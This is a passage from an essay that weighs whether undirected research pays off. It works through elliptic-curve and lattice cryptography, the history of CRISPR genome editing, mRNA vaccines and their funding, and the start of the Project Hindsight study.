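The mathematics in RSA is old and elementary, so elliptic-curve cryptography, which Neal Koblitz and Victor Miller proposed independently in 1985, is a better test of the argument for pure research. An elliptic curve is the set of solutions to an equation such as *y*² = *x*³ + *ax* + *b*. To add two points on it, one draws the line through them, finds the third point where the line meets the curve, and reflects that point in the horizontal axis. Cryptographers apply the same rule in modular arithmetic, using algebra instead of a drawing. Adding a point to itself *k* times is quick, but nobody knows a quick way to recover *k* from the result on a well-chosen curve. Alice and Bob can therefore agree on a key much as they did with powers of 5.

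Designers of elliptic-curve systems rely on theory that number theorists developed over generations, for example on how many points a curve can have. A team that needed this theory in 1985 could hardly have produced it in a few months, though it might have produced Euler's theorem in that time. However, the deeper theory mostly made public-key systems more compact. Regenscheid (2026), in slides for the American standards agency NIST, lists an elliptic-curve signature scheme with a 64-byte public key and an RSA scheme of the same strength with a 384-byte key. Compactness is useful on a smart card or a busy server, but it is a smaller advantage than having public keys at all.

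Elliptic curves also led to a clear case of an unforeseen use, though it was bad news for people who had relied on a key-exchange scheme called SIDH. Cryptographers had been looking for such schemes because a large enough quantum computer could break RSA, the Stanford key exchange and ordinary elliptic-curve systems. In SIDH, Alice and Bob start from the same elliptic curve and each take a secret path through a huge network of other curves. Each step is an isogeny, a map from one curve to another that respects the addition of points. Alice and Bob also each publish where their secret path sends certain points, so that the other can complete the exchange.

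In 1997 the number theorist Ernst Kani published a theorem that, among other things, describes when a surface built from one pair of elliptic curves can split into another pair. In 2022 Wouter Castryck and Thomas Decru used it to break SIDH. *POKEx* (2026) explains that in their attack, the attacker cuts the secret path into short pieces, guesses one piece at a time, and checks each guess using Kani's theorem and the published points. If a path has 100 steps with three choices at each, there are 3¹⁰⁰ possible paths, far too many to try, but an attacker who can check each step separately needs at most 300 guesses.

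Kani could not have given a true impact story for this in 1997, because SIDH did not exist yet. Researchers with a defined purpose again used an existing theorem, this time to attack a system instead of building one. Their finding also benefited everyone who had not yet adopted SIDH, since a hostile government might have found the attack first and kept it secret.

### Lattices

Cryptographers have had more success with lattices, regular grids of points in hundreds of dimensions. Finding the grid point nearest to a given position seems very hard when you have only a poor description of the grid. Cryptographers can use this difficulty by publishing many equations in some secret numbers, each with a small random error. Anybody could solve the equations with school algebra if they had no errors, but nobody knows a fast way to solve them with the errors, even on a quantum computer.

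Number theorists studied lattices in the nineteenth century, long before anyone used them in cryptography. Cryptographers first used them to break ciphers. Shamir broke the knapsack system with new lattice-based results from the Dutch mathematician Hendrik Lenstra. Later researchers built ciphers on the lattice problems that such methods could not solve.

NIST called for quantum-resistant schemes in 2016 and published its first three standards on 13 August 2024, according to its page *PQC Standardization Process* (2017, updated June 2026). Two of them, ML-KEM for agreeing on keys and ML-DSA for signatures, use lattices. The third, SLH-DSA, is a distant descendant of Lamport's idea. It signs messages with hash functions, which scramble data irreversibly and need hardly any number theory. NIST says that organisations "can and should" use all three now. In March 2025 it also selected HQC, which,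 like McEliece's system, relies on error-correcting codes. In June 2026 it was still working on a standard for Falcon, another lattice signature scheme.

So the first standards took eight years, even with a stated goal and a large body of existing mathematics. The list also weakens any claim that number theory is indispensable, since hash functions and codes can now do much of what only number theory did well in the 1980s.

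### The two premises

In its strict form, the unforeseeability premise holds for Fermat and Euler. Neither had any idea of a computer network, and nobody could have described to them the steps that led to one. Hardy's remark adds some support, because he knew number theory as well as anyone alive and still saw no use for it 33 years before Cocks's note. This is better evidence than Polanyi and Russell failing to think of a use for relativity, since nobody is known to have been building public-key systems in 1940. The premise fails for the work of the 1970s. Ellis, Diffie and Hellman described the use before they had a mathematical function that would make it possible, so they could easily have met a demand for an impact story. The RSA paper acknowledges funding from the National Science Foundation and the US Navy.

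The exclusion premise is harder to defend. A funder can stop research only by withholding something the researcher needs, and a number theorist needs little beyond time, books and paper. Fermat was a lawyer who did mathematics in his spare time. Professional mathematicians could also have truthfully promised funders a different benefit, well-trained engineers. Hardy himself thought that technique was the most useful thing in mathematics and that students learned it mainly through pure mathematics. The premise is more plausible for the theory of elliptic curves, which many specialists developed over a long period. A strict funding requirement kept up for a century might have reduced their number. But that is a guess, and without elliptic curves, public-key cryptography would still have worked with longer keys, at least until somebody made lattice-based cryptography practical.

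Low cost also helps the case for undirected mathematics, because in the expression *pv/c* a very small *c* can justify a very small chance of success. The long lag before the payoff weakens the case. Fermat died in 1665 and Cocks wrote his note in 1973, so more than three hundred years passed before the theorem was used this way. Most of that delay had nothing to do with the mathematics. Until the 1970s few people wanted to send secret messages to strangers over a network, and without computers they couldn't have raised 200-digit numbers to 200-digit powers. Once Ellis had stated the problem, GCHQ had a practical answer in under four years, and the MIT group needed only months.

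People working on an urgent problem can therefore get a great deal from existing mathematics if they know it or can find someone who does. This is a reason for an alignment funder to hire a few people like Cocks, but a much weaker reason to pay for new number theory, because the theorems that helped in the 1970s had been in print for generations.

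## How did a study of bacterial immunity become genome editing?

Genome editing means changing the DNA of a living cell at a chosen place. The best-known method, CRISPR, adapts a defence that bacteria use against viruses. Japanese researchers found part of that defence by accident in 1987, and in December 2023 American regulators approved a treatment for sickle cell disease that uses CRISPR. Unlike number theory, most of this work needed laboratories and grants, so funders could have stopped it.

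### How bacteria cut viral DNA

DNA is a long molecule built from four chemical letters, and cells copy parts of it into a similar molecule, RNA. Many bacteria carry a stretch of DNA in which one short sequence repeats again and again, with a different sequence, called a spacer, between each pair of repeats. These repeats are called CRISPR, short for "clustered regularly interspaced short palindromic repeats". The genes beside them carry the instructions for Cas (CRISPR-associated) proteins.

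A bacterium that survives a viral attack can store a fragment of the virus's DNA as a new spacer, which its descendants inherit. The bacterium copies the whole row of repeats and spacers into one long RNA molecule. In the kind of system that most genome editors use, a second small RNA, called tracrRNA, binds to the repeats, and enzymes cut the long molecule into short guides, each containing the sequence of one spacer. A guide and its tracrRNA then join a protein called Cas9, which cuts both strands of DNA that matches the guide and has a particular short sequence next to the match. The bacterium's own spacers also match the guides, but they lack that neighbouring sequence, so Cas9 does not cut them.

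To edit a gene, a biologist makes a guide with about 20 letters that match the chosen place and puts it into the cell with Cas9. There are about 1.1 trillion (4²⁰) possible 20-letter sequences, and the human genome has only about three billion letters, so a random sequence will rarely occur twice. Real genomes are not random, and Cas9 tolerates some mismatches, so biologists still have to check for cuts in the wrong places.

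Cas9 only makes the cut, and the cell changes the gene when it repairs it. The cell may join the loose ends directly, often losing or adding a few DNA letters, which can disable the gene. If the biologist also supplies a piece of DNA that matches the sequence on both sides of the cut, the cell sometimes uses it as a template and copies the new sequence into the gene.

### Repeats with no known purpose

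Yoshizumi Ishino and his colleagues at Osaka University were studying *iap*, a gene in the gut bacterium *E. coli*. According to *Type II CRISPR/Cas9 approach in the oncological therapy*, they accidentally cloned part of a CRISPR along with it. They reported 29-letter repeats separated by 32-letter spacers, but did not know what they were for. Researchers soon found similar repeats in the tuberculosis bacterium. By 1997, according to *Bacterial CRISPR Regions*, they were using the spacers to tell its strains apart, a medical use that came before anyone knew what CRISPR did for bacteria.

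Eric Lander's *The Heroes of CRISPR* (2016) gives a detailed account of what followed. Lander led the Broad Institute, which had a financial stake in the story, so his judgements about credit need more caution than his dates.

Francisco Mojica began his doctorate at the University of Alicante in 1989, in a laboratory that studied a salt-loving microbe from nearby marshes. He found the repeats in the first piece of its DNA he examined, and spent the next decade trying to explain them. When he returned to Alicante as a lecturer, the university gave him hardly any money or laboratory space, so he searched DNA databases by computer instead. In August 2003 he found that a spacer in one strain of *E. coli* matched a virus to which that strain was resistant. Of the roughly 4,500 spacers he checked, 88 resembled known sequences. *The CRISPR-Cas System and Clinical Applications of CRISPR-Based Gene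 Editing in Hematology* reports that 47 of these matched viruses and 10 matched plasmids, small pieces of DNA that bacteria pass to one another. Mojica concluded that CRISPR was an immune system.

*Nature* rejected Francisco Mojica's paper without review because its editor thought the idea was already known. A second journal decided the paper wasn't novel and important enough, and two more turned it down before the *Journal of Molecular Evolution* published it in February 2005. In Lander's account, no editor objected that the work had no use.

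Gilles Vergnaud, who worked for the French defence ministry, published much the same idea a month later. The ministry, which feared Iraqi biological weapons, had asked him in 1997 to develop ways of tracing a germ to its source. He and Christine Pourcel compared 61 samples of plague bacteria from an outbreak in Vietnam and found that some had gained new spacers, many of which matched a virus. Four journals had rejected their paper. In September 2005 Alexander Bolotin, at the French agricultural research institute, also reported that spacers came from foreign DNA.

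Because three groups were so close together, a funder who rejected Mojica in 2003 would have delayed the discovery by months. Rejecting him ten years earlier might have done more harm, because he was one of the first to see that the repeats in very different microbes belonged together. But the tuberculosis researchers had found their repeats independently and had a practical reason to keep studying them.

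### Protecting yoghurt

Makers of yoghurt and cheese lose batches when viruses infect their bacterial cultures. Philippe Horvath, who had written his thesis on sauerkraut bacteria, joined the French culture maker Rhodia Food in 2000. His tasks included preventing these infections. He heard about CRISPR at a conference in 2002 and began using it to identify bacterial strains. By late 2004 he had noticed that resistance to viruses was associated with particular spacers. The Danish food company Danisco later bought Rhodia Food.

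Horvath then tested the idea with Rodolphe Barrangou of Danisco and Sylvain Moineau, a virus specialist at Université Laval in Quebec. They exposed a vulnerable strain of a yoghurt bacterium to two viruses and found that the survivors had added pieces of viral DNA to their CRISPRs as spacers. Strains with several new spacers were more resistant, while viruses with a single changed letter in the matching sequence could get past the defence. They also showed that resistance depended on the gene for Cas9. Their 2007 paper was the first experimental proof that CRISPR is an immune system. Danisco could have justified the work entirely by its interest in healthy cultures.

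### Two laboratories in 2008

John van der Oost of Wageningen University had won a large Dutch grant for a different project when a colleague introduced him to CRISPR in 2005, and he spent part of the money studying it. With Stan Brouns and others, he gave *E. coli* artificial spacers against a virus, and the bacteria became resistant. This was the first time anyone had deliberately programmed the system. In his final report to the funder, van der Oost praised its policy of letting researchers change their plans, the same kind of flexibility Nelson had recommended.

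At Northwestern University, Luciano Marraffini and Erik Sontheimer tested whether CRISPR attacks DNA or the RNA that cells copy from it. They used a *Staphylococcus* strain that had a spacer against plasmids carrying antibiotic resistance. They split the matching part of a plasmid gene by inserting a sequence that removes itself from RNA copies, so the match was broken in the DNA but intact in the RNA. The bacterium no longer blocked the plasmid, so CRISPR had to be acting on DNA. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) helped pay for this work.

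### From guide RNA to an editing tool

Emmanuelle Charpentier was studying RNAs that regulate genes in *Streptococcus pyogenes*, which causes throat infections, when she found tracrRNA. She had not been looking for CRISPR. With Jörg Vogel, she catalogued the bacterium's RNA and found that one of the most common kinds came from right beside its CRISPR and matched the repeats. Without this RNA, the bacterium could not make working guides. They published the finding in 2011.

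Virginijus Šikšnys, a biochemist in Vilnius, had studied DNA-cutting enzymes for two decades and was bored with them until he read the Danisco paper. He showed in a test tube that he could choose where Cas9 cut by changing the guide. In April 2012, *Cell* rejected his paper within a week, and it came out elsewhere in September. By then Charpentier and Jennifer Doudna, an RNA specialist at Berkeley, had published a similar demonstration in *Science*. They had also fused the guide and the tracrRNA into one molecule, which made the system simpler to program.

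Other biologists had wanted such a tool for years. In the mid-1990s they learned that cutting both strands of DNA makes a cell much more likely to accept new DNA at that spot, so they needed an enzyme they could direct to any gene. They built some from proteins called zinc fingers, and in 2005 a team at a company used them to correct a disease mutation in human cells. After 2009 they had an easier method based on TALEs, proteins from a bacterium that infects plants. Both methods required a new protein for each new target, while CRISPR requires only a new guide.

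Feng Zhang, who had helped adapt TALEs for mammals, was still looking for a better editing tool when he heard a lecture on CRISPR in February 2011. In January 2013 he reported editing human and mouse cells with Cas9, and George Church of Harvard published similar results alongside his. Without CRISPR, biologists would probably have kept editing genomes with the older proteins, more slowly and at greater expense. The value of the CRISPR research is therefore the improvement over those methods, which is large but smaller than the value of genome editing as a whole.

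### When an honest impact story became possible

Before Mojica's discovery in 2003, nobody could have given a true impact story linking the repeats to genome editing. Researchers had wrongly guessed that the repeats helped with gene regulation or DNA repair. By 2005 Danisco had a true impact story about protecting its cultures, but the premise that payoffs can't be foreseen still held for medicine.

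In September 2008, Sontheimer and Marraffini applied for a patent that included cutting and correcting genes in cells with nuclei, such as human cells. Their paper, published that December, said that the ability to destroy chosen DNA "could have considerable functional utility", especially if the system worked outside microbes. This impact story was honest but had a large gap. They had no experiments in cells with nuclei, and the CRISPR system in the bacterium they studied was too complicated to be a convenient tool. They eventually abandoned the patent application, and Cas9 came from bacteria that other researchers studied.

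Their Northwestern grant abstract for the NIH, reproduced by the research-grant database Grantome, instead says that understanding CRISPR would help in developing treatments to slow the spread of antibiotic resistance, and does not mention genome editing. Occupational Health & Safety's *Northwestern Researchers' Method May Tame Resistant Bacteria* (2008) presented the December paper in the same way.

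This fits poorly with the exclusion premise, because the laboratory had a credible impact story and would have passed a gate that required one. But the story gave little indication of the eventual payoff. A funder who ranked projects by their expected effect on antibiotic resistance would have missed most of this one's value.

Some people told the right impact story and were not believed. Allele Biotech (2015), a California company, recalled that soon after the 2012 *Science* paper it applied for a government grant to move CRISPR into mammalian cells. In December the reviewers concluded that this would not work because such cells pack their DNA too tightly. A few weeks later, Zhang and Church published results showing that it worked. The company has an interest in appearing far-sighted, but Lander also reports that experts were still sceptical that September. As in Hellman's case, dropping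 the demand for an impact story would not have helped the applicant.

### Lander and his critics

Lander's article caused an uproar. Tracy Vence's *“Heroes of CRISPR” Disputed* reported that it did not disclose the Broad Institute's ongoing fight over CRISPR patents. Genotopia's *A Whig History of CRISPR* argued that Lander praised little-known scientists generously but reduced Doudna and Charpentier to two contributors among many, partly by giving Šikšnys top billing. Jezebel's *How One Man Tried to Write Women Out of CRISPR* quoted Doudna's complaint that Lander refused to show her many passages about her lab's research before publication. Church, who had worked with Zhang, said Lander had not checked enough facts and had overlooked many younger researchers.

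These objections mostly concern credit for the work of 2011 to 2013, so they barely change the account of Mojica or Danisco. They do affect how complete the impact story was in 2012. Lander described the move into human cells, which Zhang made at the Broad, as a major uncertainty. The other side in the patent dispute had an interest in calling it routine. If Lander is right, Doudna and Charpentier's suggestion of genome editing was still a bold conjecture when they published it. The 2008 date is less open to dispute, since Marraffini and Sontheimer's remark is in print.

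Funders tell the story differently. The NSF concentrates on Doudna and Charpentier and mentions that it had supported Doudna's earlier research. The European Research Council's *CRISPR CAS technology a revolution in gene editing* (2024) presents CRISPR as proof that curiosity-driven science can "swiftly transform into practical and beneficial knowledge". The council selects projects on scientific excellence alone, without set priorities, so it is also defending its own policy. Lander wrote that medical breakthroughs often have "completely unpredictable origins", but he also listed military need and better yoghurt among the early researchers' motives, so it is wrong to count CRISPR as a success for curiosity alone.

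### The medical payoff

Casgevy, the treatment approved in 2023, is for sickle cell disease and a related disorder, beta thalassaemia. In sickle cell disease, faulty haemoglobin, the protein that carries oxygen in the blood, distorts red blood cells and causes attacks of severe pain. Doctors collect the patient's blood stem cells, and technicians use Cas9 to cut a control region of the BCL11A gene. According to Mondaq's *FDA Expands Indication For Vertex’s CASGEVY To Children Aged Two Years* (2026), the edited cells then make high levels of fetal haemoglobin, which the body normally replaces after birth. The patient needs intensive treatment to clear the bone marrow before the cells are returned. Casgevy thus also depends on knowledge of how the body controls haemoglobin, which is unrelated to bacterial immunity.

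The approval came 36 years after Ishino's observation, 18 years after Mojica's paper, and 15 years after the first honest impact story, in 2008.

On 1 July 2026 the FDA (2026), the American drug regulator, extended its approval of Casgevy to children aged two and over. In a trial of 11 sickle cell patients aged 5 to 11, all eight whom researchers could assess went at least a year without a severe pain crisis. Few people have had the treatment so far. BioSpace's *Vertex's Casgevy becomes first approved gene therapy for young kids* reports that about 300 patients started the process in 2025 and about 150 reached their first cell collection.

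In February 2025 a baby known as KJ became the first person to receive a CRISPR treatment designed for one patient. He had a severe liver disorder that lets ammonia build up in the blood. His doctors used a base editor, a later version of the tool that changes a single DNA letter without cutting both strands, and delivered it to his liver in tiny fat particles. A year later, the Children's Hospital of Philadelphia (2026) said he was walking and talking and needed less medication, but that the treatment "isn't a cure". The work drew on an NIH-funded genome-editing consortium. In July 2026 the hospital announced a further government award of up to $38.9 million for personalised treatments.

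Regulation is now one of the main obstacles to repeating this for other children. The FDA proposed a special route for such treatments in February 2026, but BioSpace's *Gene therapy leaders aim to help more Baby KJs* reports that one company closed the next month, reportedly because each drug would still need its own application. Later that year, the FDA published draft guidance that would let one application cover edits for many mutations, according to BioSpace's *Plug-and-play gene therapy*.

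No regulator has yet approved a CRISPR treatment that edits cells inside the body. Intellia Therapeutics (2026) has applied to sell one for hereditary angioedema, a disease that causes attacks of swelling, and the FDA aims to decide by 10 March 2027.

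## What does the history of mRNA vaccines show?

Messenger RNA, or mRNA, carries a gene's instructions to the part of a cell that makes proteins. In late 2020 regulators cleared two COVID-19 vaccines based on mRNA, one from the American company Moderna and one from Pfizer and its German partner BioNTech. Katalin Karikó and Drew Weissman of the University of Pennsylvania had solved one of the main problems with such vaccines fifteen years earlier, and they won a Nobel Prize for it in 2023. The Nobel committee's scientific summary, *Discoveries concerning nucleoside base modifications* (2023), says their discovery "demonstrates the value of basic research". It does, but Karikó wanted to make medicines from the start, and for years she could not persuade reviewers to fund the work.

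### How the vaccine works

Many older vaccines contain a weakened or inactivated virus, which manufacturers must grow in eggs or vats of cells. An mRNA vaccine contains only the instructions for one viral protein. In the COVID-19 vaccines, that protein is the spike, which the virus uses to get into cells. The recipient's own cells make the spike and display it on their surface, and the immune system learns to recognise it. The mRNA soon breaks down. To make a vaccine against a different virus, manufacturers change the sequence and keep almost everything else.

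Anyone who wanted to use mRNA this way faced three obstacles. Enzymes in the body destroy RNA quickly. The oily membrane around a cell keeps RNA out. The immune system responds to foreign RNA with inflammation, as it would to an infection. *Future Impact of mRNA Therapy on Cardiovascular Diseases* explains that this response also stops cells from making protein and can kill them, so it defeats the purpose of the treatment as well as making the patient ill.

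Researchers at first had more hope for vaccines made of DNA, which is much more stable than mRNA. But DNA has to reach the cell's nucleus, while mRNA only has to get through the outer membrane. DNA vaccines that worked in small animals also did poorly in people.

### Making mRNA and getting it into cells

Biologists identified mRNA in 1961 while looking for what carries information from genes to the places where cells make proteins. They could not have told a true impact story about vaccines, because nobody could yet make mRNA with a chosen sequence. That became practical in 1984, when Paul Krieg and Douglas Melton produced mRNA in quantity using an enzyme from a virus that infects bacteria. When they injected the mRNA into frog eggs, the eggs made the protein it encoded.

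Institutions sometimes include loosely related research in the early history of mRNA vaccines. *The Long History of Rapid Vaccine Development*, from the MIT Koch Institute, includes Phillip Sharp's discovery in the 1970s that cells cut and rejoin their RNA before using it, and notes that he was not thinking about vaccines. Vaccine mRNA doesn't need this step because manufacturers make it in its finished form.

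Work on delivering mRNA into cells had a clearer purpose. In 1978 researchers got mRNA into mouse and human cells by trapping it in liposomes, tiny fatty bubbles. Philip Felgner then developed positively charged liposomes, which hold negatively charged RNA much better. In 1989 Robert Malone and his colleagues used them to deliver the mRNA for luciferase, the enzyme that makes fireflies glow, and the cells produced the enzyme. A few months later, Jon Wolff, Felgner and others injected mRNA into the muscles of mice. According to *Recruiting In Vitro Transcribed mRNA against Cancer Immunotherapy*, they included bare mRNA only as a control for mRNA in lipids, but the muscle made the protein anyway. The finding was serendipitous, but it came from a project that already aimed to deliver genetic material.

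Other groups soon tried medical uses. In 1992 one group briefly reversed a form of diabetes in rats by injecting mRNA for a missing hormone, and in 1993 another used mRNA from influenza to provoke an immune response in mice. So by the early 1990s mRNA vaccines in general were no longer an unforeseeable payoff, although nobody could have predicted COVID-19.

Positively charged lipids had harmful side effects in animals. Pieter Cullis's laboratory at the University of British Columbia addressed this with lipids whose charge depends on acidity. These lipids are positively charged in acid, where they bind to the mRNA as a particle forms around it, but they lose their charge in the body and so do less damage. Companies screened large numbers of these lipids to find better ones. The resulting lipid nanoparticles dealt with two of the obstacles by protecting mRNA from enzymes and carrying it into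 cells.

### The inflammation experiment

Weissman wanted a vaccine against HIV, and in the late 1990s Karikó offered to make him mRNA for one of the virus's proteins. They put it into dendritic cells, which alert the rest of the immune system to an infection. The cells made plenty of protein but also released strong inflammatory signals. At first the inflammation seemed useful for a vaccine, since activated dendritic cells are better at starting an immune response, and a researcher who cared only about vaccines might have left it alone. But Karikó also wanted to use mRNA to replace proteins that patients lacked, and for that the inflammation was harmful. Rockefeller University's *Katalin Karikó* says this is why she resolved to get rid of it, before either of them knew that it could interfere with vaccines too.

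Some kinds of natural RNA cause much less inflammation than others, which gave them a clue. RNA consists of four basic building blocks, and cells chemically alter some of them after assembling the molecule. Mammals do this far more than bacteria. In *Suppression of RNA Recognition by Toll-like Receptors*, Karikó, Buckstein and colleagues (2005) tested whether these alterations keep the immune system from reacting to RNA. They made RNA in the laboratory with one or two of the normal building blocks replaced by altered versions, put it into human cells, and measured the signalling proteins the cells released.

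One set of cells carried the RNA sensors TLR3, TLR7 and TLR8, and unmodified RNA activated all three. Each of the five alterations the team tried largely or completely prevented activation of TLR7 and TLR8, but only two did so for TLR3. In dendritic cells taken directly from blood, only altered forms of the building block uridine, including pseudouridine, stopped the response. In dendritic cells grown in the laboratory, altering only 14 to 29 of an RNA molecule's 1,571 building blocks cut the release of one inflammatory protein by about half.

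The 2005 experiments did not test whether modified mRNA produces more protein or works in animals, both of which Karikó and Weissman showed in 2008. The 2005 paper reads like curiosity-driven research, and mentions "the design of therapeutic RNAs" only in the last line of its discussion. Penn Medicine (2005) likewise presented the result as an explanation of how the immune system distinguishes the body's own RNA from other RNA. A historian with only these documents could easily conclude that Karikó had no use in mind. This is a reason for caution with older cases, such as Hertz's, in which people infer a researcher's motives from the published science.

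Karikó also relied on research that had no such purpose. Biochemists discovered pseudouridine in 1951, before anyone had identified mRNA. As with Euler's theorem in cryptography, somebody with a practical problem found an old result that helped solve it.

### Companies, coronaviruses and 2020

Three companies took up the technology. CureVac started in 2000 and hoped to make vaccines for both cancer and infectious diseases. BioNTech followed in 2008 with a plan for cancer vaccines tailored to each patient, and Moderna in 2010 with plans to reprogram cells and deliver therapeutic proteins. DARPA, the American military's research agency, also funded mRNA vaccine work in the early 2010s because it wanted protection that could be ready soon after an unfamiliar germ appeared. By 2017 companies were testing mRNA vaccines in people against rabies, Zika and two strains of bird flu.

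Around then, Moderna began working with Barney Graham's team at the US National Institutes of Health on a vaccine against MERS, a disease caused by another coronavirus. A coronavirus's spike protein changes shape when the virus fuses with a cell, and a vaccine works better if it exposes the immune system to the pre-fusion shape. The researchers held the MERS spike in that shape by inserting stiff protein building blocks called prolines at certain points. Earlier work on influenza had shown that this could prevent such a change. The researchers could apply the same method to the COVID-19 spike almost at once, and Jason McLellan's group determined its detailed structure in early 2020.

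Maclean's, citing the *New York Times*, reports that Moderna had a vaccine design within two days of China releasing the virus's genetic sequence. Most of the remaining time went on testing and manufacture. Developers saved time by running stages of their clinical trials in parallel, but this meant spending money on vaccines that might fail. The American government's Operation Warp Speed took on much of that risk by backing several vaccines of different types, paying for trials and factories, and ordering doses before anyone knew whether the vaccines worked. Moderna received development money, while Pfizer declined it but had a large advance order.

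In the final trials, the Pfizer vaccine had an efficacy of 95 per cent against COVID-19 with symptoms, and Moderna's had 94 per cent. An efficacy of 95 per cent means that about five people fell ill in the vaccinated group for every 100 who did in an unvaccinated group of the same size. Both vaccines were in use within about a year of the outbreak.

The Pfizer-BioNTech and Moderna vaccines contained a derivative of pseudouridine in place of all their uridine. CureVac's vaccine used unmodified mRNA at a lower dose, and its trial volunteers developed fewer protective antibodies. The Nobel Prize summary cites this as evidence that the modification was critical, because it allowed the other companies to give enough mRNA to protect people. The comparison is imperfect because CureVac ran its trial later, when variants that were harder to neutralise had spread. But it suggests that without Karikó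 and Weissman, or someone else who made the same discovery, the mRNA vaccines of 2020 would have been noticeably worse.

The technology was ready in 2020 partly by luck. Nobody knew when a pandemic would come, and if one had come in 2010, mRNA vaccines against infections would not yet have been tested in people. The time premise holds in this case, but a funder who needed the vaccine by a fixed date could not have counted on having it.

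### An impact story that reviewers did not believe

Karikó became interested in the medical potential of mRNA as a student in Hungary in the 1970s. Nordic Life Science's *Katalin Karikó* reports that her doctoral adviser always reminded her to ask, "Is this good for therapy?" At Penn, where she started in 1989, she worked with the cardiologist Elliot Barnathan on an mRNA treatment for heart disease, and later hoped to help the brain repair itself after a stroke. Her simple impact story was that many patients need more of some protein, and that mRNA can make their cells produce it and then disappear like an ordinary drug, without changing their genes.

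Katalin Karikó applied for many grants, and reviewers rejected every application. In 1995 she reached the end of her time as a research assistant professor without a promotion, and Penn let her stay only if she accepted a demotion. In an AFP interview published by Medical Xpress (2023), she recalled that the university had expected her to leave. In 2009, after the main results had been published, she asked for her old rank back, and someone at the university told her she was not of faculty quality.

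This case fits neither the unforeseeability premise nor the exclusion premise as usually stated. Karikó could say what her research was for, and could have given an impact story to any funder who demanded one. She expected to use mRNA to replace missing proteins, whereas its first great success was a vaccine. But she was right about the tool and most of the steps, which is about as much as a funder can reasonably ask of an applicant. The reviewers misjudged her story, so the case is evidence about whether reviewers can tell good impact stories from bad ones. It provides little evidence about whether researchers can supply them.

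The history of mRNA vaccines also shows how one judgement can count several times. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *A Penn official once told Katalin Karikó she was ‘not of faculty quality’* (2023), her department chair assessed her by "dollars per net square footage" of laboratory space. By using this measure, Penn was mostly repeating the grant reviewers' verdict on her science rather than making its own. The reviewers shared the general opinion that mRNA was too fragile to use. Having several funders does not help much if they all rely on people who think alike.

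Karikó could continue her research because a few colleagues had money or influence of their own. Barnathan paid her salary, and when he left, David Langer, a young doctor she had trained, persuaded the head of neurosurgery to hire her. Neither had to convince a committee that mRNA would work. For alignment, this supports giving some experienced people small budgets to spend on work they believe in, even where most grants go through formal review, though it doesn't show that applicants need no reason for their work.

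### Were the sceptics reasonable?

The reviewers had good reasons for doubt. Until 2005 nobody knew how to prevent the inflammation, and no suitable lipids existed for use in people. *mRNA-Based Personalized Cancer Vaccines* says that most companies that had worked on mRNA vaccines moved their money elsewhere in the 1990s, because stable liposomal mRNA was still far too expensive to make. These companies stood to profit from success, so their departure is better evidence that the doubts were reasonable than a committee's opinion is. Karikó, working in a clinical department, was also proposing research that larger and more experienced groups would not attempt. Her early plans for heart disease and stroke did not quickly succeed. Even now, *mRNA-based therapies* lists delivery to particular cells and tissues among the main remaining problems.

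A low chance of success is not enough to justify rejection, though. If a project costs $1 million and success would be worth $1 billion, even a 1 per cent chance is worth $10 million. Reviewers could have been right that Karikó would probably fail and still wrong to reject her application. But other applicants could make the same argument by promising equally large payoffs, and no funder can afford them all. To show that the reviewers chose badly, we would have to compare her application with those they funded and with the other unlikely projects they rejected. A single famous success cannot show that they chose badly, for the same reason that it cannot support the frequency premise. How well reviewers' scores predict results in general is a statistical question.

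The scepticism is harder to excuse after 2005, when a published paper answered the strongest objection. *Nature* had rejected the paper without sending it to reviewers, and for years other researchers cited it only a few times a year, according to Times Higher Education's *Vaccine pioneers overcame rejection and demotion to win Nobel*. One exception was Derrick Rossi of Harvard, who used modified mRNA to turn ordinary cells into stem cells. His 2010 paper drew attention to the method and helped launch Moderna. The 2005 paper reported a laboratory result about inflammation and left the delivery problem open, so a careful reviewer in 2006 could still have had doubts, but would have had much less reason to dismiss the idea altogether.

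### Public funding in 2025 and 2026

People still disagreed about whether to fund mRNA research after the vaccines succeeded. Undark's *Under Trump, mRNA Skepticism Threatens a Promising Technology* (2026) reports that in May 2025 the US Department of Health and Human Services cancelled a $766 million contract with Moderna that included work on bird flu vaccines. In August it cancelled 22 more mRNA projects, worth nearly $500 million. Health Secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr. said the technology carried more risks than benefits and the money would go to broader vaccines that still work when viruses mutate. The department said the cuts did not affect its other uses of mRNA, according to Euronews' Russian-language *Минздрав США отзывает финансирование в 500 миллионов на разработку мРНК-вакцин* (2025).

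Kennedy had a point about mutation, because antibody levels fell fairly soon after vaccination and people needed boosters, especially against the Omicron variant. But manufacturers can update an mRNA vaccine faster than any other kind, which partly answers his complaint. His claim about risks fits the evidence poorly, because the vaccines protected against severe disease and death, and the Nobel Prize summary describes serious side effects as exceptionally rare.

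Companies have become more cautious too. Moderna's chief executive said in January 2026 that the company did not plan to invest in new late-stage vaccine trials, and blamed growing opposition to immunisation among American officials. In February the FDA refused to review Moderna's mRNA flu vaccine, then agreed a week later to review it. An FDA panel has since backed the vaccine unanimously, according to BioPharma Dive's *Vaccine development*. Work on other diseases continues. An experimental treatment from Moderna and Merck, given with an existing drug, reportedly reduced the risk that cancer would return or kill the patient.

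Marty Makary, then FDA commissioner, defended the cuts on different grounds from Kennedy's. In BioSpace's *FDA’s Makary Backs mRNA Vaccines but Says Companies ‘Can Fund Their Own Research’*, he said he believed in the technology, but its makers had earned over $50 billion and taxpayers should support research that nobody else would fund. Weissman told Undark that private money had helped with a few projects but was "very minor" overall. He works in the field that lost the grants, but Nelson and Arrow's reasoning supports him on some of the cancelled work. A firm can expect to sell a seasonal flu vaccine every winter, but it has much less reason to develop one for a bird flu that may never spread between people, however valuable that vaccine would be if the virus did spread.

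## How often does undirected research pay off, and after how long?

Number theory, CRISPR and mRNA are famous examples because they succeeded, so they cannot show how often undirected research leads to something useful. Since the 1960s, several groups have tried to measure this, either by tracing useful technologies back to the research behind them or by following a set of papers or grants forward. Only the second method can give the success rate *p* that the frequency premise depends on, but the first came earlier and has had more influence on arguments about research budgets.

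### Project Hindsight

In the 1960s the US Department of Defense had to justify its research budget. One objection was that it could rely on research paid for by NASA and the NSF instead. The department responded with Project Hindsight, in which teams of military scientists and engineers examined 20 weapon systems, including the Polaris and Minuteman missiles, a transport aircraft, naval mines and a howitzer.

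The teams searched each system for science or technology that the equipment it replaced had not used. They asked the engineers where each advance had come from, then asked that source the same question, and so on until they reached the person who had the original idea. They called each step an event, meaning a new idea and the work that tested it. The final report, *Project HINDSIGHT* (Office of the Director of Defense Research and Engineering, 1969), covers 710 events, of which 91 per cent were technology and 9 per cent science.

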